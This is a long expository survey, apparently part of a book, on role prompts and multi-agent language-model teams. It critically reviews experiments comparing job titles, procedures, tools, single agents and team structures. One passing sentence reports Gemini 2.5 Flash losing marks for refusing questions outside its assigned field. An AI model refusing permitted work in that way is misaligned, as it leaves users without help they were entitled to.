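The product manager in the spreadsheet team has a backstory with "ten years in online retail" and knowledge of "what shoppers complain about", but the backstory contains no actual complaints. The agent can find those only with its tool for searching old customer messages. If the company wanted to simulate customers trying the new download button, it would be reasonable to test backstories, preferably ones built from what real customers had said and done.

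## Job titles compared with procedures and tools

Most role descriptions combine an identity with a capability, which is a specific tool to use or procedure to follow. The product manager agent has an identity, "ten years in online retail", and a capability, its search tool. In a code reviewer's description, "You are a meticulous code reviewer" states the identity, and "Check the new code against each numbered requirement" gives a procedure.

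### Five titles, four kinds of help

Orogat and colleagues tested job titles and procedures or tools, separately and together, on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model wrote programs that learn to predict one column of a dataset from the others. Its prompt either gave it no title or called it a data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer. The researchers tested each of these five conditions with nothing added, with a plan the model wrote first, with a procedure based on how data scientists work, and with a tool that returns a profile of the dataset.

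The datasets come from an earlier system for generating such programs, which Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm (2025), in *CatDB*, describe. Four of the five tasks involve sorting rows into classes, and their scores are F1 scores. For a single class,

$$F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2T}{2T + E},$$

where $T$ is the number of rows the program correctly puts in the class, and $E$ counts the rows it wrongly puts in or leaves out. With several classes, researchers usually average the scores. The fifth task, Utility, predicts a number, so its score is an average error and lower is better.

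| Dataset | Rows | No title | "Data Scientist" | Own plan, no title | Procedure, no title | Procedure and "Data Scientist" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 229,907 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 42.0 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Volkert | 58,310 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 65.0 | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| EU-IT | 1,253 | 35.0 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| WiFi | 98 | 37.3 | 37.3 | 37.0 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| Utility (error) | 4,574 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.068 |

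On the Yelp data, where the program predicts star ratings, the title "Data Scientist" left the score at 41.9. The procedure alone raised the score by 54.1 points, and adding the title to the procedure raised it by another 4 points.

The other titles did no better on their own. On Yelp and WiFi, all five conditions had the same F1 score to one decimal place, so the model may have written nearly the same program each time. Asking the model to plan first didn't help either, perhaps because its own plan contained only steps it would have taken anyway, whereas the procedure came from outside the model.

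Orogat and colleagues conclude that developers should "Encode expertise as workflows, not as role names." The first column of titles supports the advice against role names quite well, at least for this model. The support for workflows comes mainly from Yelp and Volkert. The procedure added less than 2 points on EU-IT and nothing on Utility, and the apparent 30-point gain on WiFi mostly disappears on closer inspection.

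### What the procedure fixed

*CatDB* suggests why the same kind of help can work on one dataset and fail on another. In EU-IT, the program has to predict people's job positions, but the data list the same position under several spellings. A program that treats each spelling as a separate class will be marked wrong when it chooses another spelling of the right job. When the system merged the duplicates, its test score rose from 39.2 to 91.8. The general procedure that GPT-4o-mini received evidently didn't lead it to merge them.

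The Yelp data had a different fault, in that some columns held lists, such as "Golf,Roofing,Movers", that other systems treated as single values. In *CatDB*, splitting the lists and cleaning other columns raised the score from 66.8 to 98.2. That experiment used a different model and measure, so its numbers aren't directly comparable with the F1 scores. But changing how the program handled the data produced a similar kind of jump, with the same job title.

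The perfect score on Yelp is still somewhat suspicious. Perfect predictions on real data can mean that information about the answers leaked from the test rows into training, for example because a program copied rows from rare classes before setting the test rows aside. A procedure that encouraged this step would raise the score without improving the predictions. The high score in *CatDB* makes a legitimate score near 100 more plausible, but only inspecting the generated programs could show whether there was a leak.

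It is also unclear whether the title caused the last 4 points. With the procedure, all four titles reached 100.0 and the condition without a title reached 96.0, but the researchers ran each combination only once. If one of the five runs happened to produce a slightly weaker program, there was a one-in-five chance that it would be the run without a title. The large number of rows doesn't remove this problem, because every prediction in a run comes from the same program.

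Orogat and colleagues defend single runs by citing a different experiment, in which accuracy varied by at most 4.1 points across five runs. Those scores were averages over 100 questions. A score that depends on one generated program could vary more, and *CatDB* repeated some of its comparisons ten times because results varied even with the model's randomness set to zero.

### One row in the WiFi data

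The WiFi results seem to contradict the claim that titles don't matter. With the data-profile tool, F1 was 62.0 without a title, 75.9 for "Engineer" and 78.6 for "Researcher". The "Researcher" title may help the agent make better use of a summary of the data, but the whole dataset has only 98 rows, and the scores are consistent with a test set of 20 rows.

The formula gives 75.9 if the program correctly places 11 rows in one class and makes 7 errors, since $22/29 = 0.759$. It would also have placed 2 rows correctly in the other class, for 13 correct predictions in total. Averaging the score over both classes, weighted by their size, can give 62.0 for the same 13 correct predictions. The figure for "Researcher" fits 6 errors, since $22/28 = 0.786$. On this reconstruction, the 16.6-point gap comes from one extra correct row and a change in how the program calculated the score.

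The same problem inflates the procedure's effect on WiFi. With no title and no procedure, the published precision, recall and F1 are consistent with 9 correct predictions out of 20 and scores averaged over two equal classes. With the procedure, they are consistent with 11 correct predictions and scores for only one class. Averaging over both classes would lower the procedure's F1 from 67.0 to about 48.7. Random guessing would get 10 predictions right on average, so neither program had learned much.

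The WiFi results therefore can't show whether titles interact with tools. Orogat and colleagues say the profile tool helped only where the obstacle was a lack of knowledge about the data. They advise giving an agent tools when it lacks information and a procedure when it lacks a method. That seems sensible, but testing it would need repeated runs on larger datasets, all scored the same way.

### Stronger models and rigid procedures

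GPT-4o-mini is much less capable than the models developers now use for agents, and the researchers acknowledge that results may differ for models that follow instructions better. The procedure could help a stronger model less if that model already checks for lists and duplicate labels without being told, or more if it follows complicated procedures more faithfully.

In another experiment, Orogat and colleagues found that the effect of a planning feature in CrewAI depended on the model. The feature asks the model for a plan in a fixed format before it answers. Qwen-7B, a small open model, broke the format on 84.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 13.0% to 3.4%. When it could write the plan as ordinary text, its accuracy rose to 28.7%. The leading models never broke the format, but their accuracy hardly changed with either kind of plan, and the plan required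 an extra call.

The format of a procedure can by itself lower a weak model's score, and a strong model may not need the procedure. We can't infer from the gains on Yelp and Volkert how much a procedure would help Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Having a tool and using it

An agent won't necessarily use a tool it has been given. Orogat and colleagues tried two instructions in an otherwise identical trip-planning agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When the instruction described the search tool as optional, the model never called it and failed to produce a valid plan. When the instruction described the tool as the way to get prices, the model called it and finished the task. Anthropic's Opus 5 used the tool under both instructions.

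The words that helped the weaker model named an action, much like the behavioural anchors in the investigation games. A title such as "travel expert" would not have told it what to do. A developer who needs the search to happen every time can also write it into the harness as a fixed step.

That choice explains much of the difference in calls and input tokens between the two trip-planning teams described earlier. The LangGraph team made 4 calls and used 138 input tokens, while the CrewAI team made 7 calls and used 2,677. Both teams had a planner and specialists for flights, hotels and the budget, and both planned a four-day trip from Boston to New York for $500.

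In the LangGraph version, ordinary code ran the search tool and the calculator at fixed points, so the model needed no tool descriptions and did not choose when to use the tools. In CrewAI, tools belong to agents, so each of the three specialists needed one call to request its tool and a second to process the result. Those three second calls account for the entire difference between CrewAI's seven calls and LangGraph's four.

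The three second turns account for only part of the difference in tokens. CrewAI's calls averaged 382 input tokens, so three average calls would use about 1,150, a little under half of the gap. (The second turns were probably longer than average, because they had to include the tool's result.) At that average, the other four calls would still have used around 1,500 tokens, compared with 138 in LangGraph.

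Some of that remainder is CrewAI's own prompt text. On a trivial question with no tools, CrewAI sent the model 168 tokens and LangGraph sent 14. The rest would include tool descriptions and the planner's delegation prompts, which are hidden, so an exact breakdown isn't possible.

A job title is only a few tokens long, so the trace mostly measures the tokens used by the system CrewAI builds around roles. LangGraph also lets developers attach tools to agents, which would have raised its token use. LangGraph's low figure also excludes the developer's work in deciding where each search belongs. That work is worthwhile for a task that always follows the same steps, but less so when the agent has to work out what to look up. The trace compares only token use, so it doesn't show which team planned the better trip.

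### Roles written as contracts

A developer can define a role by what the rest of the system needs from it. *Roles with Rails* (Ge and Guo, 2026) defines roles this way for SERO, a multi-agent system that automatically adds and removes agents as it practises on sample tasks. Without restrictions, SERO might delete the only agent that can write the final answer in the required format.

Each agent in SERO has a role card with eight fields. They hold its name, its instructions, two descriptions of its capabilities, a rule for what its messages should contain, a setting for randomness, its type, and a flag that can protect it from removal. The type says whether the agent sets up the task, does specialist work, checks it or writes the final answer. Any change to the team has to preserve five "contracts":

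- Some agent still covers each required capability.
- Messages can still pass between the agents.
- Checking remains possible.
- One protected agent makes the final decision.
- The answer keeps the format that the scoring program expects.

The card for the "Calendar Slot and Conflict Checker" shows how specific such a role can be. The agent compares everyone's free time and returns a table of possible meeting slots, each marked valid or invalid with a reason. Its instructions allow one meeting to start exactly when another ends, and require the agent to reply "not a calendar task" to any other kind of request. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost marks for refusing questions outside its assigned field, but here a refusal is a planned output, and the other agents can carry on.

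SERO enforces slightly less than the word "contract" implies. Ordinary code checks that the final agent exists and receives the other agents' messages. But the rule about what a message should contain is a sentence in a prompt, and the model may not follow it. Only the list of agents and their connections are guaranteed in the way a programmer would expect from a contract.

Ge and Guo tested SERO on planning problems, questions about tables, and competition mathematics and physics. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a single prompt averaged 47.6, the original role cards 57.1, and SERO's edited team 66.5. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 39.3, 44.1 and 45.6. With Qwen3-8B, a fixed, hand-designed team scored slightly higher than SERO (40.5 against 39.8). SERO used about six calls per task, compared with one for the single prompt. Three attempts with a majority vote scored about the same as the single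 prompt, so extra calls alone don't explain the gains.

### Which parts of the contract system helped

The researchers removed one part at a time from the Gemini version to see what each contributed. The planning test has two scores, one that gives partial credit and one that requires a fully correct plan.

| Part removed | Competition problems | Tables | Planning, partial credit | Planning, fully correct |
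|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full system) | 65.37 | 64.95 | 81.31 | 57.33 |
| Credit | −1.70 | −1.37 | −10.02 | −13.22 |
| Changes to the team | −0.30 | −1.51 | −1.16 | −1.11 |
| Protection | −1.02 | −1.63 | −1.27 | −1.22 |
| Learning which changes to make | −1.62 | −2.14 | −1.48 | −1.44 |

"Credit" is SERO's estimate of how useful each agent is. At intervals during training, SERO runs a task with the full team and again without agent $i$, and calculates

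$$\text{credit}_i = \text{score with agent } i - \text{score without agent } i.$$

This applies the logic of a no-role baseline to a whole agent. SERO combines these results with quicker estimates, based on how similar the agents' messages are to the task and to one another, to decide which agents to call and in what order. On the planning problems, removing credit reduced performance far more than removing any other part. Choosing among the existing specialists seems to have mattered much more there than creating new ones.

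The evidence is weaker for the protections that give the paper its title. Removing them lowered scores by 1.0 to 1.6 points in a single run, and the full system's scores varied about that much between runs on two of the tests. Some versions varied far more. The original role cards scored 64.4 on the competition problems in the run used for these comparisons, but averaged 53.0 over three runs.

The evidence for testing changes before keeping them is better. Ge and Guo also tried a version that added agents and removed unprotected ones at random, and kept the changes whether or not they helped. With Gemini, it averaged 55.2, compared with 57.1 for the original cards and 66.5 for SERO. With Qwen3-8B, its scores on the planning problems varied widely between runs.

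None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a job title. The cards contain titles as well as procedures, and some of their instructions open with phrases such as "You are a symbolic derivation specialist". Removing an agent removes its title, procedure and place in the team all at once. Ge and Guo didn't try the same cards under unrelated names.

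## When one model plays every member of the team

Because the members of the spreadsheet team share one model, a developer could replace them with a single agent that plays each role in turn. If the work is just as good, the benefit came from the steps and instructions, and the developer didn't need separate agents. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (Jiawei Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues in theory that this replacement loses nothing, and then tests that claim.

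### A team as a graph

They describe a team as a graph $G = (N, E)$. Each node in $N$ is an agent $n_i = (b_i, p_i, \tau_i)$, where $b_i$ is the underlying model, $p_i$ the system prompt and $\tau_i$ the set of tools. The edges $E$ are ordinary code that decides which agent works next and what it receives. In a homogeneous team, every $b_i$ is the same model $b$. The spreadsheet team has three nodes, with edges from product manager to engineer to reviewer, and perhaps one back to the engineer for when the reviewer finds faults.

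At step $t$, the harness uses the team's history so far, $h_{t-1}$, to choose the next agent, $i_t$. Given that agent's prompt and the history, the model writes a message. The harness then adds the message and any tool result to the history, which becomes $h_t$.

Proposition 1 concerns a single agent that receives the same prompt and the same visible history at every step. Its complete record of work, $H_T$, then has the same probability distribution as the team's:

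$$H_T^{\text{single}} \stackrel{d}{=} H_T^{\text{multi}}.$$

The proposition has three conditions:

- A tool always does the same thing when given the same input.
- The choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and tool results.
- The software picks the model's words by a fixed rule, such as always taking the most probable token, or else both versions use the same random numbers.

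The proof is by induction. Both versions start from the same request, $h_0$. Suppose that after $t-1$ steps every possible history is equally likely in the two versions. From any one of those histories, the harness chooses the next agent by the same rule. The model then reads the same text, so each possible message has the same probability, $b(m_t \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1})$. The tools return the same results. Every possible $h_t$ is therefore equally likely in both versions too, and the argument repeats until the work is finished. (The third condition is stricter than it needs to be. Independent random draws would also give equal distributions, while shared random numbers make the two records match word for word.)

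For the spreadsheet team, the single agent would start with the product manager's prompt and the search tool. The harness would then replace that prompt with the engineer's, supply the specification and switch the tools, and later do the same for the reviewer. It would also have to hide the engineer's failed tests from the reviewer, as the original harness does. The model would receive the same calls as before, so the "single agent" and the "team" would differ only in the developer's name for them.

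Either condition can fail in practice. A software test that passes or fails at random violates the first condition. A harness that calls in a second reviewer whenever the engineer takes more than ten minutes violates the second, because the history doesn't record the time taken.

### The program reads different text

The program that Jiawei Xu and colleagues actually ran keeps the system prompt and adds each new role's prompt to the end of one growing conversation, as if the user had sent it. By the time the model reaches the reviewer's instructions, its context also holds the product manager's prompt, the engineer's prompt and everything written under both. In the spreadsheet team, that would include the engineer's false starts.

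A model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has already read in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Each result depends on all the tokens before it, so the software can reuse the cache only if the text still begins the same way. Changing the system prompt at the top therefore costs more than adding text at the end, because the model has to recompute everything after the change.

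Suppose three agents take turns reading a shared history that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 to 3,000 tokens. Separate calls without a shared cache process 6,000 input tokens in total, while one cached conversation processes 3,000. The saving shrinks when the agents have little text in common. An engineer agent that makes forty calls in a row can already reuse its own cache, so merging the team into one conversation saves only the repeated processing of text that different roles share.

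The proposition therefore doesn't cover the program that produces the savings, because the program it covers can't reuse the cache from one role to the next. Only experiments can show whether the program that reuses the cache works as well.

### Scores and costs in one conversation

Jiawei Xu and colleagues ran two kinds of automatically designed workflow, first as separate agents and then as one conversation. AFlow, an earlier system, searches for a good arrangement of prompts and steps. OneFlow, their own version, favours fewer agents with longer prompts. GPT-4o-mini executed both kinds of workflow. HumanEval and MBPP test programming, GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and HotpotQA and DROP test question answering from passages. Each cell shows the change from separate agents to one conversation, averaged over three runs.

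| Test | AFlow score | AFlow cost | OneFlow score | OneFlow cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 → 91.1 | $0.20 → $0.20 | 91.6 → 92.1 | $0.03 → $0.02 |
| MBPP | 78.8 → 78.8 | $0.39 → $0.28 | 81.1 → 81.4 | $0.07 → $0.06 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 → 92.9 | $1.13 → $0.70 | 93.0 → 93.3 | $0.62 → $0.39 |
| MATH | 55.6 → 53.8 | $2.34 → $2.04 | 53.4 → 54.1 | $0.82 → $0.68 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 → 68.4 | $1.44 → $0.53 | 73.5 → 73.5 | $0.28 → $0.28 |
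| DROP | 83.1 → 81.1 | $0.77 → $0.35 | 81.1 → 81.7 | $0.32 → $0.28 |

OneFlow's average score rose slightly in a single conversation, from 79.0 to 79.4. AFlow's average fell from 78.9 to 77.7, with the largest loss on HotpotQA, where scores varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points between runs. If AFlow's workflow there compared several attempts at an answer, sharing a conversation may have spoiled the comparison, because each attempt could copy earlier ones. A plain request with no workflow averaged 72.9, so both workflows kept most of their advantage over it.

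The costs for GPT-4o-mini are estimates because the researchers couldn't control OpenAI's cache. They counted each token in the final conversation once, as an ideal cache would allow. On that basis, the total cost of the six tests fell by 35% for AFlow and 20% for OneFlow.

They measured real running times only with Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on HumanEval. Moving AFlow from separate calls to one conversation cut its time per problem from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds and raised its score from 86.8% to 90.5%, or about six problems out of 164. OneFlow's score hardly changed, but its time rose from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds. The cache roughly made up for the extra reading in the longer conversations but didn't clearly save time.

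### Giving both sides the same computation

Five agents that talk for three rounds make about fifteen calls to the model. If such a team beats a single call, the extra computation may be the reason. A simpler way to use the same computation is to ask the model the question several times and take the most common answer.

In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined the results of nine studies. In 123 comparisons, the team beat a single call and the study also had a baseline that sampled several answers. Against that baseline, 53 of the 123 gains disappeared, though only 15 of those 53 had been clearly larger than chance. In one of the studies, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single run and 71.5% for a debate among five agents. A majority vote on the five agents' first answers, taken before they had read one another's, scored 74.7%. The debate had therefore made the five answers worse,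 even though it scored 4.5 points higher than a single run. Most of the nine studies set out to question multi-agent systems, so the counts don't measure how often gains disappear in the field as a whole.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent and each team had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. One team had named roles: two Solvers, a Fact Extractor and a Skeptic, with a final call to combine their work. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

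| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Named roles | Debate | Steps in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 37.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 38.7% |

Most of the teams' lead at 100 tokens comes from two Gemini models, whose budget setting only loosely controls how much they think. With larger token budgets, the single agent matched or beat every team on average. It also used fewer tokens than the teams, which was possible because the limit was only a maximum.

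The preceding tests involved no tools. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested agents that handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. Their team had one agent to plan and talk to the customer, one to operate the database and one to advise on company policy, all on the same model. The team could write up to four times as many tokens as the single agent used in a fairly long conversation. Across 13 pairings of a model with a type of business, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 and tied in one. In the 12 pairings in the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average.

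About three-quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. The researchers removed the token limit for the three pairings where the single agent was weakest. The team then matched the single agent in two, using 2.7 and 5.5 times as many tokens, and stayed 10 points behind in the third.

Part of the trouble was a flaw in how this team was built. The planning agent never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and only a quarter of the changes it ordered went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi found a partial fix but didn't repeat the full experiment with it. A better-built team might lose by less, but a single agent with its own tools can't have this flaw.

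Teams sometimes outperform a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a relative gain of up to 80.8% on financial analysis for a team with a central coordinator. But in the same study, a single agent achieved about 3 to 5 times as many successes per token as three of the four kinds of team. The study's rule of thumb is that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time. In the two Yang and Shi pairings where the single agent was clearly below that level, the team still did worse, by 13 and 22 points.

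### Separate contexts and parallel work

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect little from dividing the work. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that agents produce from $C$ and pass to one another. If $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; C).$$

A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the text it summarises. If a customer writes that the spreadsheet must open in an old program, and the product manager leaves that out of the specification, the engineer can't recover the requirement. Human specialists have to accept such losses because they can't share a memory. *Context as a Resource* (2026) points out that copies of one model can continue from the same context without a written handover.

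The inequality describes what a perfect reader could learn, but models aren't perfect readers. Tran and Kiela damaged the context of a Qwen model to see when a team would catch up with a single agent. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but a team working in sequence was clearly better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it.

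Long jobs can do similar damage on their own. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes engineering agents that lose track of their constraints as failed attempts fill the context, and then change simulation parameters arbitrarily. Using several agents doesn't prevent this if the harness sends every message to all of them, as many group-chat systems do, because the agents divide the work but still share the same context. The system in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) keeps each agent's tool calls separate and uses an access list to determine which other agents' outputs each agent can read.

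This benefit comes from controlling what the model reads, so a developer can get it with one agent by clearing or summarising the agent's context between steps, as the software in the investigation games did.

Separate calls can also run at the same time, so three agents checking three files finish sooner than one agent checking them in turn. A single shared conversation loses that speed advantage. Working in parallel doesn't by itself improve the answers. Tran and Kiela's team of parallel workers, each with its own subtask, scored 36.9% with a limit of 1,000 thinking tokens, compared with 41.8% for one agent.

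### Different models and private information

One model can't stand in for a team whose members run on different models. Jiawei Xu and colleagues tested such a team in what they call a pilot study, using AFlow to design workflows that combined GPT-4o-mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. These workflows averaged 79.5 on the six tests, about the same as OneFlow in a single GPT-4o-mini conversation (79.4) and slightly below OneFlow using only Haiku (80.4). A workflow designed by hand might combine the two models better.

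Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found a much larger benefit from mixing models. They had 2 to 16 agents vote on answers to seven tests, using three small open models. At the best team size for each arrangement, giving agents on the same model different personas raised accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. Teams with different models reached 71.5% without personas and 76.9% with them. The single-model figures are averages over the three models, so mixed teams may have gained partly by following their strongest member. Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes, and *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents writing code overlook similar security flaws.

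Agents might also hold different information. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a small Llama model and a choice among four candidates. All five agents saw four facts that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. The agents chose the right candidate 7.7% of the time when they voted independently and 18.2% when they debated, both below the 25% expected from guessing. A single call with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens.

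The agents mostly failed to share what they knew. They mentioned all of their private facts in only 6% of problems. The debate did no better than when the researchers replaced the agents' messages with messages about other problems. A more capable model might share its facts more reliably. But if the harness can put all the facts in one context, as it could here, splitting them up only creates a problem for the agents to solve. The split makes sense when the developer has a reason for it, such as protecting privacy or having a reviewer read the code without the engineer's explanations.

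### Specialist roles on hard mathematics problems

*AgentGroupChat-V2* (Gu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that seems to favour giving each agent its own role. Teams of two to five agents, all running on Qwen2.5-72B, discussed 100 of the hardest problems in MATH for two to five rounds. When each agent had a different speciality, average accuracy rose from 32.5% with two agents to 53.5% with five. When every agent had the same role, "math expert", it fell from 34.5% to 31.5%. With only 100 problems, chance could easily explain the 3-point fall, but it is much less likely to explain the 21-point rise.

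Both kinds of team made more calls to the model as they grew, so extra computation alone can't explain why only one of them improved. But the two kinds of team differed in more than their titles. Each specialist's role also described a piece of work:

- finding mistakes in calculations and reasoning
- building a proof step by step
- extracting the key information from the problem
- doing the calculations
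- checking the final answer

If the agents joined in this order, the team of two had no agent assigned to read the problem closely or to calculate. Results may have improved as teams grew because the added agents filled in missing steps. The shared role contained no procedure, so it didn't direct a fifth "math expert" to do anything the first four hadn't done.

The small teams also compared poorly with a single call to the same model. In the same paper, one call with an instruction to reason step by step solved 48.25% of all the problems at this level of difficulty. The 100 problems in the team experiment may have been somewhat harder or easier than the full set, but two specialists probably still did worse than one call, and five probably did only slightly better while using many times the computation. The best result, 58%, came from five specialists and three rounds, but it was the highest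 of 16 combinations of team size and number of rounds, so chance may have inflated it.

Gu and colleagues didn't test the titles and the subtasks separately. They could have compared a team with five titles and no descriptions of the work to a team with the five descriptions under a single title. In Yang and colleagues' results, different personas on one model added half a point, which suggests that titles would contribute little. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that having distinct personas mattered, but found no strong effect of which personas the agents had. The subtasks more likely explain the result, and one agent could carry out all five in order.

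## Managers, hierarchies and simulated companies

In a homogeneous team, the manager runs on the same model as the staff, so it has no extra knowledge of management. Anything it adds must come from its position, meaning what it reads, when it acts and what the harness lets it decide. A company chart usually sets all three at once. Most experiments on managers also set them together, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered.

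### Four ways to organise a team

Dochkina argues that developers should drop both the manager and the pre-assigned roles. The experiment behind this advice covered more than 20,000 runs, with eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. Its main comparison is between four protocols, or rules for who acts when and what each agent reads first:

- Under Coordinator, one agent reads the task and gives each of the others a role and a phase of the work. They then all work at the same time.
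- Under Sequential, the agents work in a fixed order. Each one reads what the earlier agents have produced for this task, picks its own role, and either contributes or sits out.
- Under Broadcast, all the agents announce the roles they intend to take. They then read one another's announcements before making their final choices.
- Under Shared, the agents read a record of the roles taken in past tasks. They then choose roles and work at the same time, without knowing what the others are choosing.

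For the spreadsheet request, a coordinator might appoint a product manager, an engineer and a reviewer, but all three would start at once, so the reviewer would have no code to review. Under Sequential, the third agent would already have a specification and some code in its context, so reviewer would be an obvious role to pick.

Dochkina used artificial tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks, such as reviewing the security of an API, involve a single field. Third-level tasks, such as planning a company's move to a stricter security system, have several phases that depend on one another. Fourth-level tasks involve missing information and conflicting interests, as when a chief executive, a legal department and a finance chief compete for resources.

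A separate language model graded each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by the maximum,

$$Q = \frac{s_{\text{acc}} + s_{\text{comp}} + s_{\text{coh}} + s_{\text{act}}}{16},$$

so it runs from 0.25 to 1. The table shows the results of a pilot in which eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, attempted tasks from the two hardest levels.

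| Protocol | Who chooses an agent's role | What the agent reads first | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator | The coordinator's assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The agent | Finished work by earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The agent | The other agents' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | The agent | Roles taken in past tasks | 0.503 |

A larger test used 16 agents and third-level tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sequential scored 0.875 and Coordinator 0.767 (about 14.0 and 12.3 points out of 16). The gap was similar with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). All three gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

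### Free roles or finished work

These results support working in sequence, but they don't show that dropping assigned roles helps, because sequential agents both choose their own roles and read finished work before they start. Dochkina's explanation is mostly that finished work gives an agent better information than intentions, old records or one coordinator's plan.

The pilot results are consistent with this. Agents also choose their own roles under Broadcast and Shared, but they have no finished work to read, and both protocols scored well below Coordinator, which assigns roles.

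The comparison does not include a team that works in a fixed order, reads the finished work and has assigned roles. ChatDev's pipeline and the spreadsheet team both have roughly this form. If such a team also scored about 0.875, the choice of roles would not matter.

Dochkina compared free and fixed roles directly in teams of eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 both scored 0.574 with fixed roles, but Claude scored 0.594 with free roles and GLM-5 scored 0.519. On a 16-point scale, Claude's score was about a third of a point higher with free roles, and GLM-5's was almost a whole point lower. The paper gives no margin of error for either difference.

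Dochkina concludes that only models above a threshold of ability benefit from organising themselves. Two models are thin evidence for a threshold, and the paper elsewhere counts GLM-5 among the strong models. GLM-5's results also fit poorly with the paper's title. It did worse when it chose its own roles, yet it gained 12% from Sequential. If free roles explained the advantage of Sequential, GLM-5 should have done worse with it. The experiments differed in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that reading finished work more than made up for any harm from free roles.

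Dochkina also bases an argument on the gap between Claude's score of 0.875 under Sequential and its 0.689 in an experiment with fixed roles. That experiment also used twice as many agents and a different pattern of communication. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 in the same experiment, so something other than a lack of freedom probably lowered Claude's score.

The Coordinator protocol also tests a very limited kind of manager, one that assigns the work in a single call and never sees the results. A manager that reads a draft and sends it back might do better, but the comparison didn't include one.

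Under Sequential, sixteen agents have to work one after another, whereas a coordinated team needs only two steps. Based on the published efficiency figures, DeepSeek appears to have used about 47,000 tokens per task under Sequential and 28,000 under Coordinator, so extra computation may explain part of the gap. Dochkina acknowledges that the judge may give longer answers higher grades, and no human checked the grades.

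The smallest team had four agents, so the study can't show whether any of the teams was better than one agent. The sequential protocol is the closest to a single agent playing every role in one conversation, since each new role starts with all the earlier work in its context.

Larger teams didn't help. On first-level tasks, a team of 64 agents scored 0.964 and a team of 256 scored 0.967, a difference well within chance, and about 45% of the agents in the larger team took no part. Scores were already near the maximum, which left little room to improve, but Dochkina's advice to spend money on better models before adding agents seems sound.

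Dochkina also reports that teams of eight invented 5,006 different role names, and treats this as a sign that agents remake their specialities for every task. But this only counts different names, so an "API security analyst" and an "interface security reviewer" would count as two roles even if they wrote the same report.

### Principles that suit machines

The case for borrowing from human organisations doesn't have to depend on job titles. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* that organisation science has long studied when the gains from dividing work among specialists outweigh the losses from poor coordination, a problem that agent designers now face.

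They propose a simple test. An organisational principle $H$ is "constructive" if a system performs better with it, on average over a set of tasks, than with a baseline principle $H_0$. If $\bar{R}$ stands for that average performance, the condition is

$$\bar{R}(H) > \bar{R}(H_0).$$

This extends the no-role baseline to the structure of a team. For the spreadsheet team, $H$ might be the team with a rule that the reviewer can't edit the code, and $H_0$ the same team without that rule. Calling the rule "separation of duties" doesn't change either side of the inequality.

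Xian and colleagues want the principles to be "machine-compatible" because language models differ from employees in ways that matter to organisations. For example, contracts and rewards shape what employees do, whereas an agent's incentives come from whatever reward its designers specify. Some reasons for dividing labour also apply to agents. An agent with a very large set of tools needs a more capable model to choose among them, and is more likely to try to call a tool that doesn't exist. Dividing the tools among several agents makes each choice easier, but adds messages between agents, which can go wrong.

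In the paper's medical example, a "specialist" can be an agent that imitates a particular kind of doctor or one that carries out one part of a fixed procedure. Dividing a diagnosis by medical field makes it possible to select experts for each case and have them debate, while dividing it by step makes errors easier to trace because the work follows a predictable path. These accounts are preliminary, and the paper doesn't measure which approach works better.

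### Controlling what each agent can read

*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a working system for writing documents, built on the principle that different checkers should see different information. A Composer agent drafts text from source material. A Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and returns it if any claim lacks support. A Critic that cannot see the sources then marks the draft out of 100 for argument and clarity, and the pass mark is 85. Waites reasons that a critic who knew the evidence might overlook gaps in the argument that would confuse an ordinary reader.

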